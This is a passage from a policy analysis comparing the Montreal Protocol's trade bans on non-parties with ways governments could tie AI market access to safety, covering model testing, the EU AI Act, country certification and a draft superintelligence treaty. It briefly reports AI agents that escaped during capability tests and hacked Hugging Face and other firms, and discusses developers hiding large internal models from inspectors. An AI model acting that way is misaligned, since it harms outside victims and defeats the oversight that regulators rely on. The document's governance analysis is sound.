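The export rule was weaker at first. In the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4*, only developing members had to stop exporting to non-parties. Rich members could keep selling to them, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those sales from their own consumption, which the treaty calculates as production plus imports minus exports. A rich member that made 100 tonnes, imported none and sold 20 to a non-party would have reported 80 tonnes of consumption before 1993 and 100 afterwards, which brought it closer to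 its limit. Chemical exporters therefore had a reason to want their customers' governments to join the treaty. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 extended the export ban to every member.

Governments have amended the treaty five times, mostly to add chemicals, and the trade bans for the added chemicals have their own starting dates. A country that ratified the original treaty but not an amendment counts as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment.

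A country that has not joined the treaty can be exempt from the trade bans if a meeting of the members finds that it keeps to the treaty's limits and trade rules, and it has submitted data to show this. The exemption has helped governments that were slow to ratify. The list in UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* includes Belgium, Poland and Portugal, whose cases concerned the 1999 amendment. In 1993, according to UNEP's *Decision V/3*, Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey asked to extend their exemptions while they finished ratifying the 1990 amendment.

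The next ban covers products that contain the chemicals. A list of these products took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected had a year to stop importing them from non-parties. The list has six categories: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are raw materials for plastics and foam. Members never made such lists for the chemicals they added later because, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), those chemicals would have been phased out before the product bans took effect, and the main producers had already joined.

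Governments also considered banning products made with the chemicals but containing none of them. Without such a ban, a factory outside the treaty could have kept cleaning circuit boards with CFCs and exported the boards. Article 4 gave members until 1 January 1994 to decide whether a ban was feasible. Their expert panel reported in 1993 that inspectors could find traces in some products, at great expense, but none in others, including electronics cleaned with CFCs. The range of goods was also huge. The panel concluded that detection would cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer justified, and members agreed in UNEP's *Decision V/17* that a ban was not feasible "at this stage". They asked the panel to keep the matter under review, but by 1997 they had not revived the proposal.

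Under Article 4, members must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals. They may not offer new subsidies or credit for exports that would help non-parties produce the chemicals. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing alternatives is exempt.

### Whether the bans brought countries in

By 1997 the Montreal Protocol had 163 members. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people between them and no significant production. According to de Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, membership became universal in 2009, when East Timor ratified. Abman, Lundberg and Szmurlo (2022), in *Trade, Emissions and Environmental Spillovers*, found that the 1990 and 1992 amendments were not universally ratified until 2012, and the 1997 and 1999 amendments until 2014.

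De Anzizu, who wrote for negotiators of a treaty on plastic pollution, attributes the Protocol's universal membership to its trade bans. The bans are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because governments had known since 1987 that they were coming, yet apart from Mexico very few developing countries joined before 1990. Membership rose quickly after that year's meeting in London, where rich countries agreed to pay developing countries' costs of compliance. The OECD judged it impossible to separate the effect of the bans from that of the money, because both influenced countries' decisions to join, as did technical help and a ten-year grace period for developing countries.

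South Korea is the best evidence that the trade bans worked. Its production of the controlled chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, so it could probably have supplied itself. Early estimates of the cost of switching to substitutes were much higher than the funding it could expect under the treaty. But Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers, and it joined in 1992.

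Most of the threat to those exports came from the ban on goods made with the chemicals, and the members dropped that ban the following year. If trade persuaded the Korean government, the government was probably responding to a penalty that customs officers could not have enforced. Such a threat works only while the target is unsure whether the other side can carry it out.

Evidence from China suggests that demand was shifting away from CFCs even without the trade bans. Chinese refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while firms that had switched to CFC-free models sold more abroad. The treaty's ban on refrigerators containing CFCs was not yet in force, so foreign buyers were probably avoiding them for other reasons. This experience helped persuade China to bring its phase-out forward by five years.

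*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) tests whether trade agreements led countries to ratify the Montreal Protocol's amendments sooner. It uses a World Bank database of regional trade agreements, 44 of which require members to control ozone-depleting chemicals or comply with the protocol. Countries with more trade agreements ratified the amendments faster, especially where the agreements had ozone clauses. Agreements without such clauses also raised the chance of ratification, which the paper attributes to governments not wanting to endanger their new trade.

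The same study found that after signing a trade agreement, countries used more of several of these chemicals relative to their treaty targets, although most stayed within their limits. Ozone clauses offset part or all of the increase, whether or not they were legally enforceable. The results support the view that governments with more trade at stake are quicker to accept environmental rules. They do not measure the effect of Article 4, because its bans applied to all non-parties at the same time and researchers had no comparison group.

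### Money, substitutes and a shrinking market

India and China together had nearly 40% of the world's population, and both said they would join only if they got adequate financial help. The trade bans were a weak threat to them because they could make their own CFCs and sell their own refrigerators in their large home markets. Rich countries responded with the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. It started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and donors added $80 million when India and China joined. Donors agreed to provide $510 million for the next three years.

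Once the big countries had joined, the bans hurt non-members much more. A hypothetical country that exports $1 billion of refrigerators a year, spread evenly across the world market, would lose $400 million in sales if treaty members made up 40% of that market and $900 million if they made up 90%. The OECD review describes this effect as an accelerator and concludes that the Fund secured a critical mass of members, after which the bans made joining worthwhile for nearly everyone else.

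Some countries rapidly acquired capacity to make the chemicals to qualify for more compensation from the Fund. An AI treaty that paid governments to give up frontier training would create the same incentive, and a data centre built to attract compensation could also train models.

Industry was also able to move away from CFCs. In 1986 DuPont, the major American producer, announced that alternatives could be on the market in volume within five years if the company had the right incentives. Other industries insisted that no affordable replacement existed, and turned out to be wrong. In 1989 DuPont expected methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace 32% of CFC use by 2000, and by 1993 it expected 49%. Texas Instruments changed how it made circuit boards so that they needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs,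 and several of them could sell the replacements, so the firms with the most to lose from the treaty also had something to gain from it.

### Smuggling and breaches by members

Article 4 is aimed at countries outside the treaty, but much of the illegal trade has come from countries inside it. After rich countries stopped making CFCs, owners of older refrigerators and air conditioners still wanted them, and developing countries could still make them. By 1997 smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes a year. They passed off new CFCs as recycled ones, which members could trade freely, or declared that shipments were only passing through a country and then sold them there.

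Members responded in 1997 with a system of import and export licences, but rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set one up. They also adopted UNEP's *Article 4A*, under which a member that is still producing a chemical after its deadline must stop exporting recycled supplies of it. The OECD attributes part of the smuggling to the grace period for developing countries, because legal trade with them made illegal trade easier to hide. An AI treaty that let some members keep training larger models for a few years would create a similar opening for illegal trade.

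The most serious known breach concerned CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make foam. In 2019, researchers used air measurements to trace new emissions to eastern China, years after China's production should have ended. Lundberg and colleagues cite this as evidence that China had increased production and consumption in violation of the treaty. The trade bans could not apply to China as long as it remained a member in good standing. The other members could in principle have suspended its rights, but Abman and colleagues note that by 2022 they had never suspended any member.

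The breach was discovered because the gas drifts across borders, where scientists can detect it without visiting the factory. A secret training run releases nothing comparable into the air, and satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its chips are doing.

### What each ban would mean for AI

An AI treaty could copy the structure of Article 4 as follows:

| Ozone treaty | Result | AI equivalent | What inspectors would need to know |
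|---|---|---|---|
| The chemicals | Ban in force from 1990 | Frontier models, as weights or hosted services | Where and how the developer trained the model |
| Products containing them | Ban due by May 1993 | Software, phones, cars or robots with a model inside | Which model the product runs or contacts |
| Products made with them | Members dropped the idea in 1993 | Text, code and designs made with a model | Whether anyone used a banned model along the way |

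Even a ban on the models themselves would differ from the ban on chemicals, because a model is made through the restricted activity but contains no trace of it. A laboratory can test a cylinder for CFCs, but a file of weights does not record how much computing power went into it or whether the developer followed safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. An official who received a foreign model could test its abilities, but the results would not show whether its developer had stayed below that limit.

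The ozone treaty suggests a way around this. Members of an AI treaty could ban all frontier models from non-parties, so officials would only have to establish where a model came from. That is fairly easy for a hosted service sold by a known company, but harder for an open-weight model that someone has altered and renamed. A non-party could earn an exemption by showing that it followed the AI treaty's rules, as Belgium and Poland could under the Montreal Protocol, but it would have to open its data centres to inspectors.

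A second difficulty is keeping the list up to date. When members tightened their limits on HCFCs, which had replaced CFCs, firms turned to HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. Lundberg and colleagues found that trade agreements amplified the shift. An AI treaty that listed only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing would push developers toward methods that needed less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train could be matched two years later with about 10<sup>23</sup>, well under the limit. Their draft therefore also restricts research on training methods, which is much more intrusive than any rule in the ozone treaty.

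Products that contain a model are the closest match to refrigerators containing CFCs. An inspector can find the weights in a phone or car that runs its own model. Software that sends requests to a model elsewhere is harder to examine, because the seller can route those requests through its own servers. A list of covered products would also be difficult to write. The Montreal Protocol needed only six categories, but a company can build a language model into almost any program.

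A ban on products made with a model runs into the same obstacle that the Montreal Protocol did in 1993, because the product doesn't show how it was made. A circuit board cleaned with CFCs is indistinguishable from one cleaned with water, and neither a program nor the design of a machine part shows whether a banned model or a person produced it. Developers can mark the output of their models, but a developer outside the treaty would have no reason to do so, and users could often remove the mark by editing.

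For steel, the EU gets round this problem by relying on verified records from the plants. But the world has hundreds of large steel mills, while anyone with an internet connection can use a model to write code. A government could demand records from the biggest foreign suppliers of software or engineering work, but their staff could still use a banned model on their own computers, and an auditor would struggle to prove it.

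This would weaken an AI treaty considerably. Much of the value of advanced AI is likely to come from the work it does, so a non-party could lose every foreign customer for its models and still profit by selling software, medicines and machinery developed with them. The Montreal Protocol threatened Korea's electronics exports before anyone had established whether the threat could be carried out. A government considering an AI treaty could probably find out from its own engineers within a week whether a similar threat was practicable.

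### How far the comparison holds

The small number of AI producers looks favourable for a treaty. Few companies can train frontier models, and the supply of chips is even more concentrated. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Governments could monitor CFCs more easily because there were few suppliers, and the same should be true of chips.

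The location of the producers is less encouraging, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which have very large home markets. The ozone treaty's bans did not bring in India or China on their own. If the United States and China both joined an AI treaty, the bans could put heavy pressure on other countries. If only one joined, the bans would fall mainly on the other, the country best able to withstand them. Their effect would then depend largely on whether Europe, Japan, India and the Gulf states closed their markets too.

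CFCs had replacements that did the same job, sometimes for less money. Buyers of frontier AI want its abilities, and many of the same abilities make it dangerous. A manufacturer can offer a refrigerator with a different coolant, but a developer cannot offer a model that is equally good at finding software flaws and useless to hackers. Older and specialised models could meet part of the demand, and the draft treaty would allow both. Where testing and safeguards can reduce the risk, a safer model may be a fair substitute for one built carelessly, and companies that already do the testing would gain from a rule that shut out those that do not. But that argument supports a safety standard better than a halt to development.

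Agreement about the harm came gradually for ozone too. Politicians and some scientists doubted the theory at first, and the Antarctic hole did much to change public opinion. Governments could then measure the damage. Dutch and American researchers estimated in 1996 that skin cancer would quadruple by 2100 without controls, but would peak at about 10% above its normal level under the rules as amended in 1992. Because a country's emissions harmed its own people, its government had little reason to think it was better off outside the treaty.

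AI experts disagree much more. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A government that sides with the majority may see a ban on its models as an attempt to hold it back. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt.

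Governments also want AI for their armed forces. Armies used halons to put out fires, but no country expected CFCs to help it win a war. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better guide to how states behave when a technology promises military power. It has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. The threat of lost trade may not deter a government that thinks its security depends on having the best models.

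Finally, models are easy to copy. Owners of old air conditioners used up their CFCs and had to buy more, so smugglers had to move thousands of tonnes every year and customs officers had many chances to catch them. Someone who wants an open-weight model needs to download it only once. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and their draft would prohibit only large amounts of further training on them. A hosted model is more like a chemical, because its provider has to keep serving it and a government can try to cut off each payment or connection.

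### What the 2025 draft treaty provides for outsiders

The draft by Scher and colleagues mentions the Montreal Protocol for a different purpose, as an example of how Congress changes domestic law after the United States ratifies a treaty. Its rules on non-parties draw on arms control, including the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and Western countries' Cold War export controls against the Communist bloc.

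The proposed agreement resembles the export side of Article 4. Members would track every AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Chip sales between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members would face a presumption of denial. Selling other advanced chips to non-members would need permission. Only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. Scher and colleagues regard access to chips as the main reward for joining, similar to the legal supply of CFCs that members of the ozone treaty kept during the phase-out.

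Under the draft treaty, a company in a non-party country could still rent chips in a member country over the internet, although inspectors would monitor those chips for prohibited training. The commentary suggests that members could also bar non-parties from renting chips or using hosted models. This would extend the idea of an export ban to services, and it would be easier to enforce than an import ban because the chips and the companies providing these services are on members' territory.

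Taiwan would need special treatment, since it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would be unlikely to accept it as a member. Scher and colleagues propose copying Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors into its nuclear facilities. The Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply with its rules would serve the same purpose.

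Much of the draft's enforcement power comes from measures other than trade restrictions. Members could gather intelligence on non-parties and help one another do so. Given credible evidence that a country was developing superintelligence, they could impose sanctions and visa bans and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or bomb its data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Montreal Protocol took 22 years to gain its last member, which was tolerable because a small country's CFCs did little damage in the meantime. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence built outside the treaty as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war. On that view, members could not rely on economic pressure that builds slowly.

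The draft has no general ban on buying AI from non-parties, so it lacks the part of Article 4 closest to a market-access condition. Members could add such a ban as a trade restriction to use before resorting to force. It would reduce foreign developers' revenue, but the chip controls would do more to stop a country that had few chips of its own. An import ban would matter most against a country that already had chips and needed foreign customers to pay for more.

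## Making market access depend on safety: model, company or country

A government can keep unsafe AI out of its market without waiting for a treaty. It can set conditions for access on the model, the company that developed it or the country it comes from, and it can hold domestic companies to the same standard.

Regulators in other industries already set conditions on products, companies and countries. Carmakers need approval for each type of car before they can sell it in the EU. A bank needs a licence as a company, whatever accounts it offers. The EU first approves a meat-exporting country's inspection system, then its individual slaughterhouses. In AI, the choice of level determines what inspectors have to see and how much of a foreign developer's work the rule can influence.

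### Testing each model before release

In the simplest design, a developer gives the regulator or an approved laboratory access to a model before supplying it to the market. The testers try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and check how easily a user can get past the safeguards. The regulator then approves the model, refuses it or asks for changes. Testers in Washington can examine a hosted model running in Hangzhou over the internet. If the model is open-weight, they can download it and also measure how much further training it takes to remove the safeguards.

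Three bills in Congress in early December 2026 would bring this sort of evaluation into American law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed.

| Bill | Who evaluates | What the government could require |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
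| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The earlier, July 2026 text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows how such a law might cover foreign developers. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A model counts as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. The definition of a developer has no nationality test. In American law, foreign commerce includes trade between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese company that trained such a model and sold API access to Americans would appear to qualify.

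Most of the duties depend on the developer's size. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year. A very large one, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, must also be assessed by a licensed verification organisation. Each higher tier carries the duties of the tiers below it, according to a summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), who co-led the bill.

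These size tests could miss foreign developers. A laboratory that trained cheaply, perhaps by distilling an American model, might never spend $1 billion. The text also counts only spending "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". A Chinese company that paid Chinese engineers, landlords and power stations could argue that little of its budget, however large, fits that description. The regulator may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although developers need less computing each year to reach a given ability. These look like drafting accidents, since Congress could count worldwide spending and let the regulator lower the threshold too.

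An approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's could apply to foreign models as easily as to domestic ones if the law defined release as supplying American customers. Hashim and colleagues do not report any special provision for foreign developers in the three bills. The SAFE AI Act relies on evaluators who work inside companies and test models before internal use and before release. The American government can place evaluators in San Francisco, but placing them in Beijing or Paris would require the consent of the company and probably of its government.

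The sponsors' outline of the SAFE AI Act, published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office as *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. That authority may be easier to use against foreign models than embedded evaluators are, because the government could act on what a model does after it reaches the market. According to Hashim and colleagues, the emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months.

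Testing every model also requires many skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on another American proposal, points out that a mandatory test is binding only to the extent that the testing agency can carry it out. Under that proposal, a developer could release its model if the agency missed the deadline. Without a deadline, a shortage of testers would delay every model, and foreign developers would suspect that their applications were being handled last.

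The regulator must also check that customers get the same model it tested, because a provider can change a hosted model without telling anyone. The July text of the FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by defining "substantial modifications", such as publishing the weights or opening the model to fine-tuning, that call for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. But a foreign provider could choose not to report such a change. Testers posing as ordinary customers could repeat some of the original tests at random. This is cheap and doesn't require the provider's cooperation, but it might miss a small change that mattered.

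### Duties on the company: the EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The provider must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

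A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before placing a model on the market there. The representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers questions from the Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules. The representative must resign if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules. The Commission therefore has a contact in Europe, but the representative cannot give the Commission access to a laboratory in another country. Providers of free and open-source models need no representative unless the model has systemic risk.

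A developer can stay outside these rules by keeping its model out of Europe. If it clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, 2025 Commission guidelines treat the European company as the provider. That company has to document and perhaps evaluate a model it did not train, which would be difficult without the developer's help. This probably discourages companies from using excluded models.

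Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model through its API or source code, require changes, and have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion, and a laboratory with €20 million could owe €15 million, three quarters of its annual revenue. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

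The Commission has not yet fined a foreign developer or taken a model off the market under these powers, but it may soon open its first formal cases. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of agents that had attacked real computer systems during tests of the agents' abilities. The agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and three other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October, citing Euronews, that the AI Office was investigating both companies. By 6 December the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal probes that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

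The companies may have a good defence. Constantin reports that some lawyers argue this kind of testing falls under the Act's exemption for research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. If an agent escaped while its developer was testing an unreleased model, the escape arguably happened during exempt work, even though its victims were outside the laboratory.

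The exemption has limits that the Commission could use. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. That definition fits poorly when an agent escapes and breaks into a stranger's server, even though the break-in happens in the real world. The Commission has a better argument under the duties for models with systemic risk, which require providers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use. Once a company sells the model in Europe, the Commission could ask how it managed those risks during testing. The argument fails if the company never sells the model there. Other EU law, including the rules against hacking, still applies to exempt research.

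If the Commission loses on this point, it would keep its authority over the models that Europeans buy but lose a way to influence what happens inside a laboratory before release. Much of the danger to people in other countries may arise at that stage.

### Certifying the country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that governments create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries instead of companies or models. The IAIO would set minimum standards for how countries oversee AI and check whether each country met them, while national regulators would deal with the laboratories. Under nuclear safeguards, by contrast, international inspectors enter nuclear facilities. Trager and colleagues expect their approach to ease fears that inspections would spread industrial secrets. Countries without enough experts could ask the IAIO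 to monitor their companies.

Members of the IAIO would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains embody AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries inputs such as specialised chips. The IAIO would have no power to punish anyone. Similarly, the Financial Action Task Force sets standards against money laundering and publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as risky.

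Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some notice, countries should have to adopt the import bans to keep their own certification. Suppose a member sells $2 billion of AI products a year to an uncertified neighbour, buys $1 billion from it, and sells $30 billion to other members. If the bans were optional, the member would be tempted to leave enforcement to others. If trading with the neighbour meant losing its certificate, it would be risking $30 billion of sales to protect $3 billion of trade. Sanctions are usually hard to organise because each government wants the others to bear the cost. Under this rule, members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans, because any member that ignored them alone would risk its certificate.

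The reversal depends on members being willing to decertify one of their own. They would probably decertify a small country. But if the offender were the United States or China, every other member would have to give up a large part of its AI supply to enforce the rule, and members would again be tempted to overlook the offence.

Making the bans compulsory would also help with goods made using AI, which show no trace of the model involved. The exporting country's law would forbid its engineers to use banned models, and its regulator would have the difficult job of detecting violations. Customs officers in other countries would only have to check where the goods came from. For goods from an uncertified country, members would have to guess which ones involved AI or exclude nearly all of them.

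### How aviation regulators judge other countries

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run a country-level scheme since 1992. When a foreign airline flies to the United States or wants to start, the FAA assesses the aviation authority of the airline's home country, rather than the airline itself, against the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. FAA assessors examine the country's laws, the number and training of its inspectors, how it licenses and monitors airlines, and whether it deals with the safety problems it finds.

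Countries that meet the standards are in Category 1 and the rest are in Category 2. After a downgrade to Category 2, a country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection but may not add flights or routes. U.S. airlines must also stop selling seats on that country's flights under their own flight numbers. If none of a Category 2 country's airlines fly to the United States yet, none may start doing so using its own aircraft and crews.

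The FAA downgraded Mexico's aviation safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. In between, Aeroméxico could not expand its American network and its partner Delta could not put its code on Aeroméxico's flights, while American airlines remained free to add flights to Mexico. The FAA downgraded India's rating in January 2014, days after the Indian cabinet approved hiring 75 more full-time inspectors, and restored it in April 2015. In both cases, a well-run airline lost business because its country's regulator was inadequate. That seems unfair to the airline, but it gives large companies a reason to press their governments for a better regulator.

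For AI, the equivalent of a downgrade would let developers in the country keep selling their existing models but not introduce new ones. This would probably hurt developers sooner than a downgrade hurts airlines, because customers may leave an AI provider whose model is a year out of date, while a five-year-old air route is still worth flying. It would also be less disruptive than an immediate ban for businesses that already depend on the models.

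The FAA has advantages that an AI assessor would lack. Its standards existed for decades before it began to judge foreign regulators by them, and inspectors at American airports can examine arriving aircraft. Trager and colleagues' proposal depends on governments first agreeing on minimum standards for AI. In 2026, few countries had regulators that could pass a demanding assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body the study found lacked the power to act on its results.

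The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries using public information and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in evaluation, verification and compliance. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents. A strict scheme would therefore start with almost every country uncertified, leaving its members with few trading partners. Trager and colleagues accept that a small group of countries may have to go first. A country that only uses AI would presumably need less to qualify than one with large laboratories, mainly control over its data centres and imports.

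Regulators also have to keep trusting one another. Aviation authorities had long relied heavily on the FAA's approval of American aircraft. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China grounded the plane two days before the FAA did, and the European regulator did its own review before letting it fly again in 2021. The failure occurred in the country with the most respected regulator and the largest manufacturer. The leading AI developers are also in countries whose governments have a strong interest in their success.

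### One safe model on sale and a dangerous one in the laboratory

All three designs face resource shuffling, as the carbon charge does. Suppose a foreign developer sells a smaller model in the home market, where it passes every test, and keeps a larger one in its laboratory. The larger model writes code, runs experiments and finds flaws in other people's software, but no customer in the home country can use it. A cap on frontier training would have stopped this work at home, so a border measure against leakage needs to affect the larger model.

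Model testing would not affect a model that the developer never submits for approval. Regulators need only access to the model on sale, so they learn nothing about the rest of the foreign laboratory. Sales of the approved model could even help to pay for the unsubmitted one. Testing can be worth doing to protect customers, but it does not address leakage in the case where leakage is most dangerous.

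The AI Act does slightly better. Its duties apply to each model on the EU market, but generally not to a model that a company uses only internally. They may apply to an internal model if it is essential to a service the company sells. The Commission may also learn that the larger model exists, for instance if the developer used it to generate training data for the smaller one, because the provider must document where its data came from. But this would not give the Commission a clear right to test the larger model.

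The July text of the FRONTIER Act would treat American and foreign developers differently here. It counts a model as a frontier model only if someone makes it available or uses it in interstate or foreign commerce. The larger model would probably meet that test if an American company ran it in its own offices, and the company would have to publish a safety framework that covered decisions about internal use. The model probably would not meet the test if a foreign company ran it only in its own country. The SAFE AI Act would reach the larger model most directly, because its evaluators would test models before internal use, but only where those evaluators had access.

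A government could close the gap by letting a developer sell any model in its market only if the developer followed the safety rules for every model it trained, anywhere in the world. The rule would cover the larger model, but inspectors would have to verify that the developer's list of models was complete.

They could do this by accounting for its computing power. A developer with 100,000 AI chips that are busy 80% of the time uses about 700 million chip-hours a year. If each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would need 28 million chip-hours, or 4% of the total. The developer's records would have to be accurate to within 4% for inspectors to be sure that it had not hidden a run of that size. Errors in recording the computing power used for customers and thousands of small experiments could easily exceed that, especially if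 the developer prepared the records itself. Inspectors would also have to look for chips that the developer rented from others or held through affiliates.

Such intrusive inspections have a precedent. Under a law Congress passed in 2020, foreign companies could be removed from American stock exchanges if American inspectors could not examine their auditors' work. China had long refused to allow this, but it agreed in August 2022, and that December the inspectors announced that they had had full access. AI laboratories, though, hold much more sensitive information than auditors' files do. An inspector who could find a hidden model might also learn how the developer had trained it, and Trager and colleagues warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain frontier laboratories' technology.

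Country certification would cover the larger model without sending foreign inspectors into the laboratory, because the developer's own regulator would have authority over all civilian training in the country, whether or not the developer sold the result. The home government would need to assess that regulator, a much smaller job than auditing every laboratory. But it would have to trust a foreign government to be strict with a company that government may regard as a national champion.

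That trust would be hardest to justify if the larger model had military uses. The proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI and excludes systems that companies build under direct state authority for the armed forces or intelligence services. A government could put the larger model under a defence contract, and the regulator could then honestly report that every civilian model met the standard. The home government might never learn of it. Countries probably would not agree to certification without this exemption, but it leaves out some of the most worrying work.

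The developer could also train the larger model through a subsidiary in an uncertified country and keep selling the smaller one from a certified country. The standards could prevent this by requiring certified countries to regulate what their companies train abroad. Export controls on chips would make it harder to build the subsidiary's laboratory.

A government can set conditions for whole countries and still assess some companies individually. In July 2007 the EU banned every Indonesian airline because it did not trust the country's regulator, and two years later it readmitted Garuda, the national carrier, after examining it individually. The last Indonesian airlines came off the list in 2018. Under a similar AI rule, developers from certified countries could sell freely, and a developer from an uncertified country could apply for access on its own by opening all its training to inspection.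 Its home country's law might prevent this. Chinese law, for example, forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without the government's approval.

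## How foreign developers and governments would respond

A foreign developer that can gain access by opening its training to inspectors must still decide whether the access is worth it. The second premise of the case for border measures is that it usually would be. The answer depends on how much the developer earns in the home market, what it costs to meet the standard and how much the standard slows the developer down. The developer's government may also have its own reasons to refuse, and ways to retaliate.

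### When compliance pays

A developer that cares only about profit complies when

profit lost by exclusion > cost of meeting the standard + profit lost through delay

The home market's value to a developer is what customers there pay minus the cost of serving them, including sales the developer expects in later years. The cost of meeting the standard covers testing, safeguards and inspections. Losses from delay are the hardest to estimate. If the rule makes a developer release its models later, some customers will go to a faster competitor. If the rule covers all of the developer's training, it will lose customers this way in every country where it sells.

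Take two invented developers that each face $100 million a year in compliance costs and a delay that costs them a tenth of their profit everywhere:

| Yearly figures | Company with large home-market sales | State-backed laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Profit in the home market | $5,000 million | $100 million |
| Profit elsewhere | $5,000 million | $3,000 million |
| Cost of tests and safeguards | $100 million | $100 million |
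| Profit lost through delay | $1,000 million | $310 million |
| Total cost of complying | $1,100 million | $410 million |
| Decision | Comply | Leave |

The company would stay even if the delay cost it nearly half its profits. The laboratory would have to earn about $444 million in the home market for complying to pay off, and it would leave even if the tests were free. Its government could replace the lost $100 million from the state budget, a small expense if it wants strong models for its armed forces.

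If the rule covers only the model sold in the home market, the delay hurts only home sales, and the laboratory's cost of complying falls to $110 million. Slightly cheaper tests would then change its decision. A condition on all of foreign laboratories' training would do the most against leakage, but it is also the one they have the most reason to refuse.

### What developers earn abroad

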